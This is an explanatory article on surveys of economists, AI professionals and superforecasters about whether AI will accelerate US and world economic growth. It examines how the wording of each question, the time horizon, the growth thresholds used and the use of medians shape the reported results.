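# Surveys of economists on the chance that AI speeds up economic growth

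## What economists are asked when they are asked about faster growth

Since 2023, research groups in the United States and Europe have asked panels of economists whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make the economy grow faster. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report that the average economist on their panel gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even "moderate" progress includes software that can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days. Yet the panel's middle forecast for US growth was 2.5 per cent a year, only slightly above the 2.4 per cent of 2021–2025.

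Some of this reflects what economists believe about how slowly technology spreads through an economy. But some of it depends on what they were asked to forecast: total output or output per person, the United States or the world, a single year or a five-year average, a best guess or a probability.

### Output, productivity and trend

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, so it rises only when the country produces more. Gross world product is the equivalent for the whole world. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, explains it as the number of people multiplied by their average income, so it can double if either the population or average income doubles.

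Karger and colleagues asked about total US GDP. In *AI and Growth*, a 2025 poll, the Clark Center asked prominent economists whether they agreed with a statement about real income per person. Growth in the two measures differs because of population growth, which can make comparisons of GDP growth across periods misleading. US output grew by 4.06 per cent a year from 1951 to 1973, but the population was growing faster then, so 4 per cent today would mean a larger gain per person than Americans had in the postwar boom. A rise in average income also doesn't show who receives it. In a comment published with the poll, James Stock of Harvard specified that his answer covered national income, including corporate profits, and said he was less confident about personal income, even about whether it would rise or fall.

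Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that does not come from using more labour and capital. TFP grows when a company produces more with the same staff and machines, but not when it doubles its output by doubling both. AI can raise GDP without raising TFP much, for instance when firms invest heavily in data centres, so forecasts of TFP growth are usually lower than forecasts of GDP growth for the same future.

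Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a different measure again. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, records an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, which the OECD translates into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. (A percentage point is the unit for differences between rates: growth that goes from 2 to 3 per cent rises by one point.)

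Trend growth is the average rate across booms and recessions, and a growth acceleration is a lasting rise above it. The trend itself can change. According to Karger and colleagues, official and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0 per cent over the medium run and 1.7 per cent over the long run. An economist who forecasts 2.5 per cent for the late 2040s is therefore predicting 0.8 percentage points more than the usual baseline, even though 2.5 per cent is also today's rate. The Clark Center's statement was about what AI "will lead to", which most naturally implies a comparison with a world without AI. A forecast of total GDP reflects ageing, trade wars and falling immigration as well as AI.

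### A higher level or a faster rate

In a 2023 paper that Cunningham summarises, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek considered what would happen if AI made cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and then improved nothing further. Cognitive work makes up about 60 per cent of the economy, so output would rise by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent. If the gain arrived evenly over ten years, annual growth would be about 1.7 percentage points higher during that decade. Growth would then return to its old rate, but output would stay 18 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

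The three economists then added a second channel, in which more productive workers also speed up innovation, permanently adding one percentage point to annual growth. In their calculation, which starts from productivity growth of 1.5 per cent a year, output after twenty years is about a third higher than at the start without AI, nearly 60 per cent higher with the one-time gain alone, and almost double with both.

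Growth over the next ten years is higher in both cases, so an economist who agrees with the Clark Center's statement could have either in mind. A forecast for the late 2040s distinguishes them better, provided the one-time gain is complete by then.

### How fast is fast

The fourteen published forecasts in Cunningham's collection range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. The lowest is a calculation of US total factor productivity by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, and the highest comes from a model of world output by the research group Epoch AI, so the two are forecasts of different quantities. Surveys and bets have used thresholds that are nearly as far apart.

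The lowest threshold for faster growth in these surveys is the word "substantial", with no number attached. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* explains that, since September 2022, its polls have used the word for an effect large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved". That definition is workable for a question about a cap on ride-sharing drivers, but for the growth of a whole economy it leaves each economist to pick a number, and most did not say which number they picked. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute did in the 2025 poll, giving half a percentage point or more of extra productivity growth, with a probability above one half. An extra half point a year leaves output about 5 per cent higher after a decade.

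In May 2023 a panel of mostly European economists was asked about a much larger rise in growth. VoxEU, which published the results, reports that the answer option for a positive effect was that AI would raise world growth to 4–6 per cent a year. World growth has averaged about 3 per cent since 1900, about one percentage point below the bottom of that range.

Ten per cent growth comes up often, probably because it is the lowest double-digit rate. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth* lists several predictions from AI insiders, including a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could push growth to 10–15 per cent a year. Karger and colleagues also cap the tails of their combined forecasts at 10 per cent to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the rest. The next threshold is 15 per cent, which *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) uses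 for a wager on growth in US real GDP per person within a single year.

The 30 per cent threshold has a clearer origin. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, took the 3 per cent average since 1900, asked whether growth could be ten times faster, and called this "explosive growth". The question came from work on AI timelines. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to about 20–30 per cent a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Explosive growth here means growth of about 30 per cent a year or more. Others use the term more loosely. For example, the 2026 bet has "explosive" in its title but sets a threshold half as high.

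Doubling times make these rates easier to compare. An economy that grows at a constant rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 128 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 141 |
| 10% | 7 | 259 |
| 15% | 5 | 405 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

Raising a forecast of annual growth from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent is a large change by economists' standards, since it brings the next doubling forward by eight years, but it is very small on the scale of the last three rows.

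### Which economy and which years

Tamay Besiroglu points out in the Asterisk debate *The Great Inflection* that double-digit growth has happened many times as "catch-up growth", when a poorer country adopts methods and machines that richer ones already have. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, compare 12 per cent growth with the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. The United States has nobody to catch up with, so 10 per cent growth would be much stranger there than in a fast-industrialising country.

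A given growth threshold is even harder for the whole world to reach if the boom stays in one country. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output adds less than four percentage points to world growth when it grows by 15 per cent. So a probability for the United States does not apply to the world, or vice versa.

The time horizon matters at least as much. Eric Maskin of Harvard commented in the 2025 poll that economists broadly agree AI will help but are quite unsure when. Two years earlier, the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* covered AI use over ten years and growth over the *following* two decades, which leaves far more time for a slow technology to raise growth. Karger and colleagues asked about two five-year windows, 2025 to 2030 and 2045 to 2050, so a burst of growth that came in the late 2030s and then faded would fall into neither.

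Averaging can also hide a break. For the first window the forecasters had to give the constant yearly rate that would take real GDP from its level at the beginning of 2025 to its level at the beginning of 2030:

(real GDP in 2030 / real GDP in 2025)^(1/5) − 1

If an economy grows by 2.5 per cent a year for four years and 15 per cent in the fifth, output ends up 27 per cent higher and average annual growth is just under 5 per cent. If it grows by 30 per cent in the fifth year, the average is still only 7.5 per cent, and fifth-year growth would have to reach 46 per cent to raise the average to 10. So someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2029 can give a forecast of average growth for 2025–2030 that is similar to growth in a good stretch of the 1960s.

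Single-year thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they can count a recovery as faster growth. A country that loses a quarter of its output and regains it the next year grows by 33 per cent in that year but is no richer than before the loss. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) avoid this problem in *Explosive growth from AI automation* by counting growth as explosive only when gross world product exceeds 130 per cent of its maximum over all previous years. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett agreed on nearly the same test in *Explosive Growth Bet*, with a deadline of January 2043.

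### Middle forecasts and small chances

Most of the headline numbers from these surveys are medians. A forecaster's median, or 50th percentile, is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The forecaster gives the outcome a 10 per cent chance of falling below the 10th percentile and a 90 per cent chance of falling below the 90th. These percentiles differ from the probability of passing a threshold, but the two are linked. Blanchard's "half a point or more, with probability above one half", for example, implies a median of at least half a point.

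Suppose a forecaster gives a 92 per cent chance to growth of around 2.5 per cent and an 8 per cent chance to growth of 20 per cent. The median is about 2.5 per cent, and the 90th percentile is also within the ordinary range, because growth of 20 per cent takes up only the top 8 per cent of the distribution. The mean is 3.9 per cent, which is high enough to suggest some chance of much faster growth. But to learn that this chance is 8 per cent, researchers would have to ask directly about the probability of growth above 10 per cent. That probability may matter most to anyone deciding how much to prepare for such growth.

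Combining many people's answers can hide even more. If sixty members of a panel expect 2.5 per cent and forty expect 15, the median is 2.5. A pooled distribution, which averages all respondents' probability distributions, still reflects the forty's answers. Karger and colleagues report both but use the medians as their main results because they think medians cancel out more of the noise in individual answers.

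The longer-range dispute is mostly about probabilities. Potlogea and Ho describe an extreme sceptic as someone who gives less than a 1 per cent chance that growth above 30 per cent a year is possible by the end of the century, and an extreme bull as someone who gives more than 99 per cent. They think both are probably miscalibrated. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen by 2100, but warn against high confidence in that figure. A respondent could agree with them and still give 2.5 per cent as a median growth forecast for 2025–2030.

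### Who the forecasters are

The economists in these surveys are mainly academics. The Clark Center's US panel draws on departments such as MIT, Harvard, Stanford, Yale and Chicago, and its members work in fields as varied as health care and auctions. Karger and colleagues looked for economists who specialize in subjects closer to the question. Of the 69 in their final sample, 24 work on AI, 43 work on growth and technological change more broadly, and the other two came from a list of especially well-known economists.

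Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Karger and colleagues recruited superforecasters who had either finished in the top 2 per cent in a year of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s, or done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their accuracy tends to persist from year to year, but they showed it on geopolitical questions, and nobody yet has a track record of forecasting how AI will affect growth in 2045.

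AI-focused forecasters first forecast what AI systems will be able to do, then derive growth from that. They include Davidson, Cotra and the researchers at Epoch AI, whose model uses computing power to estimate the share of tasks that AI can perform, and uses that share to estimate output. Some of them are economists, such as Andrei Potlogea, who lectures in economics at the University of Edinburgh. Working in AI does not by itself make someone an AI-focused forecaster. The 52 "AI experts" whom Karger and colleagues surveyed are staff of AI companies and policy researchers, but they answered the same questions as the economists and saw the same historical growth figures.

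## Polls that ask whether AI will raise growth "substantially"

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago keeps two standing panels of prominent economists, one American and one European, with more than 80 members between them. It regularly sends them a statement about the economy or economic policy. Each economist picks one of five answers, from "strongly agree" through "uncertain" to "strongly disagree", gives a confidence score of up to 10, and can add a comment. The centre publishes the answers under the economists' names.

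The headline results weight each vote by confidence. The share for an answer is the total confidence of those who chose it divided by the total confidence of all voters. When the Clark Center polled its US panel about AI and growth in 2023, 18 economists agreed, with a combined confidence of 79. Another 19 were uncertain, with a combined confidence of 87, and William Nordhaus of Yale disagreed, with a confidence of 7. The weighted share who agreed was therefore 79/173, or 46 per cent.

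A head count gives 47 per cent, so the weights made little difference overall. But one confident vote can change which answer comes first. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" with a score of 10 and explained, "I am confident that this is uncertain." Without her vote, agreement would have led uncertainty by 48 per cent to 47.

### The same phrase with different dates

The 2023 statement was that ten years of AI use would bring a "substantial increase" in how fast real income per person grows in the US and Western Europe during the twenty years after that, or roughly from 2033 to 2053. In late 2025, the centre kept the phrase about income growth but replaced "use" with "adoption" and moved the faster growth into the next ten years.

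| Panel | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Europe, 2023 | 3% | 40% | 53% | 5% |
| US, 2025 | 4% | 42% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, 2025 | 2% | 42% | 50% | 6% |

These shares are weighted by confidence, and some rows add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding. Total agreement stayed at 46 per cent in the US and rose by one or two percentage points in Europe.

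The 2025 statement should be harder to agree with, because it gives AI less time to spread and raise growth. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley agreed in 2023 partly because the distant dates fitted the slow adoption of earlier general-purpose technologies. If everyone had read the statements that carefully, steady agreement would mean that the panels had become more optimistic about timing. Consistent with this, Olivier Blanchard was "uncertain" in 2023, arguing that apparent breakthroughs do not always raise measured TFP, but the Clark Center lists Blanchard among those who agreed in 2025.

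There are other explanations, though. Some panelists seem to have had a ten-year horizon in mind already in 2023, even though the growth in question would begin only after ten years. In the Clark Center's published comments from the European panel, Nicholas Bloom of Stanford objected that ten years is far too short a time for any big invention to change GDP. Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth, on the US panel, called the net effect over the next ten years promising but uncertain. For anyone who read the statement as they did, the horizon hardly changed between the polls.

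The panels also changed. Ten of the 45 names on the Clark Center's US list for 2025 were not on the 2023 list, including Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth, who expects substantial gains. At least one panelist who stayed, Daron Acemoglu, became less optimistic, moving from "uncertain" to disagreement. The stable totals are therefore poor evidence of whether economists changed their views as AI improved. A safer conclusion is that few panelists rejected the idea in either year. In 2023, Bloom was the only European panelist who disagreed, with a confidence of 10.

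The second statement in the 2023 poll was that AI's effect on growth would be substantially bigger than the internet's over the previous two decades. In the US panel, 20 per cent agreed, 69 per cent were uncertain and 11 per cent disagreed. The European shares were 15, 76 and 9 per cent. The panelists disagreed about how much the internet had done, so the comparison does not establish how large a "substantial" effect is. Karl Whelan of University College Dublin thought the internet had raised productivity substantially for a few years before the effect faded. Richard Thaler of Chicago Booth thought the internet and the smartphone together had made no noticeable difference, and so doubted that AI would. Kenneth Judd of Stanford thought AI would have the bigger effect on measured growth because it saves on inputs, whereas the effect of companies like Facebook and Google is hard to measure.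 An economist who thinks the internet added almost nothing can agree with the statement while expecting very little from AI.

### What panelists meant by "substantial"

The centre doesn't specify how large an effect must be to count as "substantial", but it has a weaker term, "measurable", for an effect whose direction is clear even if experts would disagree about whether it is substantial.

Several of the uncommitted panelists wrote comments that fit that weaker term. Whelan voted "uncertain" in 2023 but said the effect was most likely positive. Two years later, Iván Werning of MIT was sure that the aggregate effect would be positive but unsure whether it would be substantial. In the Clark Center's European results for 2025, Antonio Fatás of INSEAD called the word "substantial" the key to the question and expected growth to be higher, but not by that much. If the centre had asked about a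 "measurable" increase, agreement would probably have been far above 46 per cent.

The economists who gave numbers had in mind a fraction of a percentage point or a little more. Blanchard's figure was half a point or more. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics put the gain in annual productivity growth at 0.6 to 1.3 points and called that significant, but warned that the confidence bands were very wide. Over ten years, that range would leave productivity about 6 to 14 per cent higher than otherwise. Two years earlier, he had voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 9 because estimates of how fast new technologies affect growth varied so much.

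Syverson gave no number but expects that the first productivity figures will probably understate the true gains and that later figures will overstate them. If so, AI could raise growth substantially by 2035 without all of the increase appearing in the official data for those years. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin attributed part of the effect to spending on building AI tools. That spending can raise growth early, even if the tools later disappoint.

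Acemoglu, whose own estimate of the gain is close to zero, wrote in 2025 that applications capable of raising productivity enough "aren't around yet". He argued that even if future systems are much better, companies would still need time to perfect the applications and fit them into complex organisations. His argument covers the next ten years and does not rule out a larger effect later.

Bloom made a broader objection in 2023, comparing future growth with past growth. GDP growth has slowed since the 1950s despite many remarkable inventions, so Bloom saw no reason to expect another one to reverse the trend. John Vickers of Oxford agreed with the same statement, assuming that "increase" meant relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, who also voted "agree", was certain that growth would be higher than without AI but uncertain whether it would be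 higher than in recent decades. Someone who shared Eeckhout's view but compared the future with the past, as Bloom did, would have had to vote "uncertain".

### A growth band that starts at the average

Putting numbers in the answers should remove some of this ambiguity. The European survey of May 2023, run by the Centre for Macroeconomics (CfM) and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), offered 4–6 per cent world growth over the coming decade as an option. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023) reports 27 answers. Sixty-four per cent chose the 4–6 per cent band, and the other 36 per cent expected no significant effect.

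Ilzetzki and Jain give average world growth over the past few decades as 4 per cent, which is the bottom of the band. The top, 6 per cent, would be a remarkable forecast. The answer therefore covers anything from no acceleration to two extra percentage points, or one to three extra points if measured against the average of about 3 per cent since 1900. The survey did not record where in the band each forecast lay.

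One comment suggests that at least some respondents were near the bottom of the band. Robert Kollmann of the Université Libre de Bruxelles thought AI was unlikely to change the long-term trend of world GDP but could lift growth by around "0.5". Ilzetzki and Jain count this as subdued optimism and discuss it with the majority's views. Adding Kollmann's half point to 4 per cent growth gives 4.5 per cent, which is inside the band even though he expected no lasting acceleration.

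Most of the panel also had little confidence in their answers. Reis, who sits on this panel too, wrote that "not confident" was the most relevant part of the reply. Only 27 people responded, so the 64 per cent is about seventeen people, many of them unsure, who chose an answer compatible with growth as usual.

### Business economists and professional forecasters

Economists at companies have given more definite answers, partly because their surveys included a smaller effect as an option. In NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), 152 members of the National Association for Business Economics, an American professional body, gave their views on how AI would affect US productivity growth over the next three to five years. Seventy-four per cent expected a modest increase, 12 per cent a significant one, and 11 per cent little or no effect. Only 2 per cent had no opinion, according to the full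 results (NABE, 2026).

Of these business economists, 86 per cent expected AI to raise productivity growth, almost twice the share of the Clark Center's US panel that agreed in 2025 that the increase would be "substantial". Only 12 per cent expected a "significant" increase, about a quarter of the panel's share. The business survey's shorter horizon explains some of the second difference, and the two groups do different work. But the answer options alone could produce much of the gap, since an economist like Werning or Fatás, who had no good option on the Clark Center's scale, could have chosen "modest" in the business survey.

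In April 2025 the World Economic Forum asked chief economists from companies and public institutions how much AI would boost world real GDP over the next decade. Its *Chief Economists Warn Global Growth Under Strain from Trade Policy Shocks* (2025) reports that 46 per cent expected a boost of 0–5 percentage points and 35 per cent expected 5–10 points. These figures are changes in the level of output, not extra growth per year, since the full report, *Chief Economists Outlook* (2025), refers to points added "to global GDP over the next decade". Raising output by 5 per cent over ten years takes about 0.5 extra points of growth a year, and raising it by 10 per cent takes just under one point. At least four in five of the chief economists therefore expected no more than about one extra point a year.

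The World Economic Forum's next surveys were about timing. In *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience but Remain Concerned about Asset Prices* (2026), published in January, roughly four in five chief economists expected productivity gains within two years in the US and China. *Global Economic Outlook Hangs in Balance between Geopolitical Headwinds and AI boost* (2026) reports that by April they expected meaningful gains to take longer in every industry except information technology and education.

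An interview with one chief economist gives a clearer idea of how big a "gain" might be. *Chief economists have clear ideas about where AI will boost productivity* (Grosskurth and Di Battista, 2026) quotes Gregory Daco of the consulting firm EY, who is also NABE's president. EY estimates that AI could lift "economy-wide labour productivity" by 1.5 to 3 per cent over a decade. That is only 0.15 to 0.3 points a year, well below Blanchard's half point, although Daco said the gains were arriving faster than previously expected. He also cited research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which the time workers report saving with AI already implies a productivity boost of about 1.3 per cent, provided they use that time productively. That figure is already close to the lower end of EY's ten-year range, so either the range is too cautious or the reported savings overstate the gain.

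Professional forecasters have also left their long-run growth forecasts almost unchanged. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) has no question about AI, but its 37 forecasters' numbers should include any effect they expected from it. Their median forecast for US growth over the next ten years was 2.1 per cent a year, the same as in early 2025. Their median forecast for productivity growth rose from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent. Higher productivity growth with unchanged output growth would normally mean that they expected slower growth in hours worked, so they may have become slightly more optimistic about technology while expecting weaker growth in the supply of workers. This inference is only approximate, because the median forecaster for output may not be the median forecaster for productivity.

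A larger revision came later in the year, when the median forecast for growth in 2029 rose from 1.9 per cent in the first-quarter survey to 2.4 per cent in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). The half-point increase is the same as Blanchard's number, but AI is only one possible cause, because the forecasters did not have to give reasons and the later survey had 32 respondents instead of 37. CP24's *Economists see slightly faster US growth, sticky inflation in 2026* (2025) describes a November 2025 survey of 42 forecasters, whose median forecast for growth in the coming year was 2 per cent. They named stronger productivity as the most likely reason for growth to exceed that.

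Economists' forecasts of interest rates are indirect evidence of how much growth they expect from AI. The neutral real interest rate is the rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. In standard models it rises when people expect faster growth, because they save less and firms want to invest more. According to the asset manager Robeco, in *Divergent*, nearly 60 per cent of economists in the Chicago centre's February 2026 poll thought AI's likely effect on this rate was negligible. That view is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting acceleration, but it is compatible with an extra half point of growth, especially if AI also increases saving in other ways.

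### Why 46 per cent agreement is not a 46 per cent chance

The share of economists who agree depends partly on how sure each one needs to be before ticking "agree". Darrell Duffie of Stanford wrote in 2025 of having clicked "agree" despite uncertainty around a median scenario of higher income, so slightly better than even odds may have been enough for Duffie. Thaler commented on the first statement in 2023 that a substantial increase "seems unlikely but who knows?", which suggests odds well below even, but voted "uncertain" rather than "disagree". Bloom doubted that AI would outdo the internet and also voted "uncertain", with a confidence of 9.

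Panels with very different average probabilities can produce the same published result. If 46 members of a panel of 100 agree, 47 are uncertain and 7 disagree, the result is close to the US one for 2025. If those who agree give a substantial increase in growth a 55 per cent chance, the uncertain 30 per cent and the rest 5 per cent, the panel's average probability is 40 per cent. If the three groups instead give it 95, 60 and 30 per cent, the average is 74 per cent.

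The confidence scores do not help to choose between them, because panelists use the scores differently. Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth agreed in 2023 with a confidence of only 2 and explained that he chose a low score because of the wide range of possible effect sizes. Hoxby used a 10 to express certainty that nobody yet had a convincing analysis. Weighting by confidence gives Hoxby five times as much influence as Leuz, although neither score is a probability of faster growth.

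The votes are even less informative about very fast growth. One economist might be sure that AI will raise growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year, while another sees a 10 per cent chance of 15 per cent growth and otherwise expects growth to stay at 2 per cent. The first can agree with the Clark Center's statement, but the second should disagree, or at most vote "uncertain", because she thinks a substantial increase is unlikely. Yet her average forecast is 3.3 per cent, well above the first economist's 2.5 per cent.

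## What economists expect growth to be, all things considered

Numerical forecasts can distinguish these two economists if each gives a range as well as a best guess. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected such forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. In Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen expected the results to remain the best available estimates for some time.

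### How the survey worked

The survey took eight hours on average. Economists and AI professionals earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, superforecasters earned $60 an hour, and members of the public received a flat $30, later raised to $40. Karger and colleagues also offered prizes of up to $500 for the best written reasons rather than for accuracy, because the 2050 forecasts can't be scored for decades.

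For each question, respondents saw background information, a definition of the quantity and a graph of its history. They first gave an all-things-considered forecast, which the paper calls "unconditional" because it assumes nothing about how fast AI advances. They then gave separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They also explained their reasoning in writing. The research team contacted respondents whose answers contradicted each other and let them revise. The team then weighted the economists' answers to match the mix of experience and continents among everyone invited, which made the GDP forecasts slightly more cautious.

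Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts of the "annualized change, in percent" in US real GDP from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, and from the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. Anyone who thought the question might become meaningless, for example because human economic activity had ceased, could enter −100 percent for the relevant percentile.

The last point on the graph of past growth was 2.4 per cent. According to the question's notes, this is the average for 2020–2024, although the paper's main text labels it 2021–2025. The 2020–2024 average includes both the pandemic recession and the recovery, so it is an imperfect measure of the trend.

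The first forecast period had also already begun. If the economy grew by 2 per cent in 2025, it would have to grow by about 4.5 per cent a year over the next four years to average 4 per cent over all five.

### The forecasts

| Group | 2025–2030: median | 10th to 90th percentile | 2045–2050: median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 1.0 to 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.4 to 5.0% |
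| AI experts | 2.5% | 1.2 to 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.2 to 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 1.0 to 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.0 to 5.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 1.0 to 3.9% | 2.8% | 1.0 to 5.0% |

The groups agree almost exactly about the period to 2030. For the late 2040s the AI experts are half a point above the economists, but with only 47 AI experts answering this question, that difference is uncertain. A 95 per cent confidence interval for their median runs from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent, while the economists' runs from 2.1 to 3.0. (The public's figure for the late 2040s is uncertain in a duller way: it is 2.8 per cent in the paper's main chart and 3.0 in an appendix table that includes a few more people.)

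The AI experts also disagree with each other far more than the economists do. A quarter of the AI experts gave a median growth forecast of 5.5 per cent or more for the late 2040s, while the top quarter of economists gave 3.0 per cent or more.

A second panel gave similar answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that surveys experts every month, asked about the same growth rates in February 2026. Its 54 economists' median forecast was 2.5 per cent for the first period and 3.0 per cent for the second. Their 90th percentile for the first period was 5.0 per cent, one percentage point higher than in the main study, so they saw a greater chance of fast growth even though their median was the same.

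Some economists who doubt predictions of explosive growth still expect growth to be further above trend than the typical economist in the survey does. In their essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10 per cent in the next 10–15 years extremely unlikely, but suggest 4–5 per cent as a reasonable baseline. The typical economist in the survey sees only about a one-in-ten chance that growth will average more than 4 per cent up to 2030, and about the same chance that it will average more than 5 per cent in the late 2040s. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Moll and Imas are writing about the period up to roughly 2040, most of which falls between the survey's two windows.

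One economist, who forecast 3 per cent growth to 2030, wrote that they expected most of AI's effect on the *level* of output to have occurred by 2050, because electricity, cars and computers each took two to four decades to raise productivity. On this view, growth would be near trend in the late 2040s because most of the gains from AI had already come, and it could have been considerably higher in the years before.

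### Faster productivity growth with fewer workers

The economists' GDP forecast is the same for both periods, but their productivity forecasts differ. Karger and colleagues asked for a median forecast of total factor productivity (TFP) growth in private business outside farming. TFP growth averaged 0.97 per cent a year over the latest five-year period.

| Group | TFP growth, 2025–2030 | TFP growth, 2045–2050 |
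|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| AI experts | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| General public | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The superforecasters expect essentially no acceleration in TFP, although their GDP forecasts match the economists'.

The usual comparison is with the computer boom of the late 1990s, which added about 0.65 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Karger and colleagues describe the acceleration that economists expect from AI as roughly half that size by 2030 and on par with it by 2050. Measured from the 0.97 per cent average, the expected acceleration is a little smaller, at 0.23 points by 2030 (about a third of the computer boom's) and 0.53 points by 2050 (about four-fifths). But the computer boom faded after several years, so a gain of this size that was still present in the late 2040s could eventually add more to output than the boom did.

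Several respondents expected TFP to rise by less than output per hour, because much of the gain would come from investment in data centres, chips and power plants. One economist also expected measured TFP to start low and rise later. When companies adopt AI, they first spend money on retraining and new procedures, which the national accounts do not count as an asset, so their costs rise before their measured output does.

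Economists expect labour productivity to grow by 2.0 per cent a year up to 2030 and by 2.5 per cent in the late 2040s, yet they expect GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in both periods. This seems to be because they also expect the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall, from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 61.0 in 2030 and 58.3 in 2050. Output growth is roughly the growth of output per hour plus the growth of hours worked, so the forecasts imply that hours will grow by about half a per cent a year up to 2030 and not at all in the late 2040s.

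This sum is only approximate, because the productivity figures cover private business alone and the medians come from different people. Still, it suggests that the typical economist expects growth in output per hour to rise by about half a percentage point, and that a stagnant workforce offsets this rise, leaving both GDP figures at 2.5 per cent.

### How the forecasts compare with official ones

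Most government agencies and private forecasters expect slower growth than the economists do. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5 per cent for 2025–2029 with nine other forecasts, including those of the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Eight of the nine were between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency whose forecasts assume that the president's policies take effect, forecast 2.8 per cent.

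Only two of the nine forecasters, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the OECD, projected growth for the late 2040s, at 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. Both figures are below the 1.7 per cent that the paper's abstract gives as the typical long-run baseline. The economists' forecast is about half a point above the usual forecast in the near term and 0.9 to 1.2 points above these two projections in the long term.

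AI does not explain the whole gap between the economists' forecasts and the official projections. Even in the scenario with the slowest AI progress, the economists' median for the late 2040s is 2.0 per cent, well above both official projections, so about half of the long-run gap would remain. Some of that remainder may still be due to AI, since slow progress includes some useful AI. Some may also be due to the graph, since someone who starts from recent growth of 2.4 per cent and adjusts it a little will end up with a higher forecast than an agency that starts from population projections.

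The official forecasts also take AI into account. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the CBO's February 2026 baseline was its first to include a specific assumption about AI and productivity. Even so, the CBO's average TFP forecasts in that year's outlook were 0.82 per cent for 2025–2029 and 1.1 per cent for the late 2040s, both about 0.4 points below the economists' forecasts.

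Philip Luck, who wrote the original paper, thinks the CBO has already assumed too much growth. US labour productivity has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022, up from 1.3 per cent in 2013–2019, but Luck attributes the increase to employers who kept spare workers during the pandemic and later let them go. Total factor productivity grew only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026, according to a San Francisco Fed measure that corrects for how intensively companies use their workers and machines. If Luck is right, the recent labour productivity figures overstate the trend, and a forecast of 2.5 per cent growth is more optimistic than it looks.

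Near-term official forecasts have since moved closer to the economists' forecasts. In September 2026 the median Federal Reserve projection for growth in 2027 was 2.4 per cent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). By then, professional forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's survey had also come to expect 2.4 per cent growth in 2029. These single-year forecasts are not directly comparable with a five-year average, but most of the near-term gap may have closed. Forecasts for the 2040s show no sign yet of a similar revision.

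### What the gap adds up to

The economists' forecast implies an economy 19 to 23 per cent larger in 2050 than the official path does. At 2.5 per cent a year, an economy that starts at 100 reaches 185 after 25 years (1.025²⁵ = 1.85). For the official path, this comparison assumes that growth is 2.0 per cent until 2030, falls steadily over the next fifteen years, and is 1.3 or 1.6 per cent in the last five. Output then reaches 151 or 156, respectively.

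Karger and colleagues estimate that real US GDP would reach $43.7 trillion in 2050 if the economists' median forecasts came true. Under the official forecast, it would be about $7 trillion to $8 trillion lower, a gap equal to roughly 30 per cent of US GDP in 2025. In 2030, the two forecasts differ by only 2.5 per cent, well within the range of ordinary forecasting errors.

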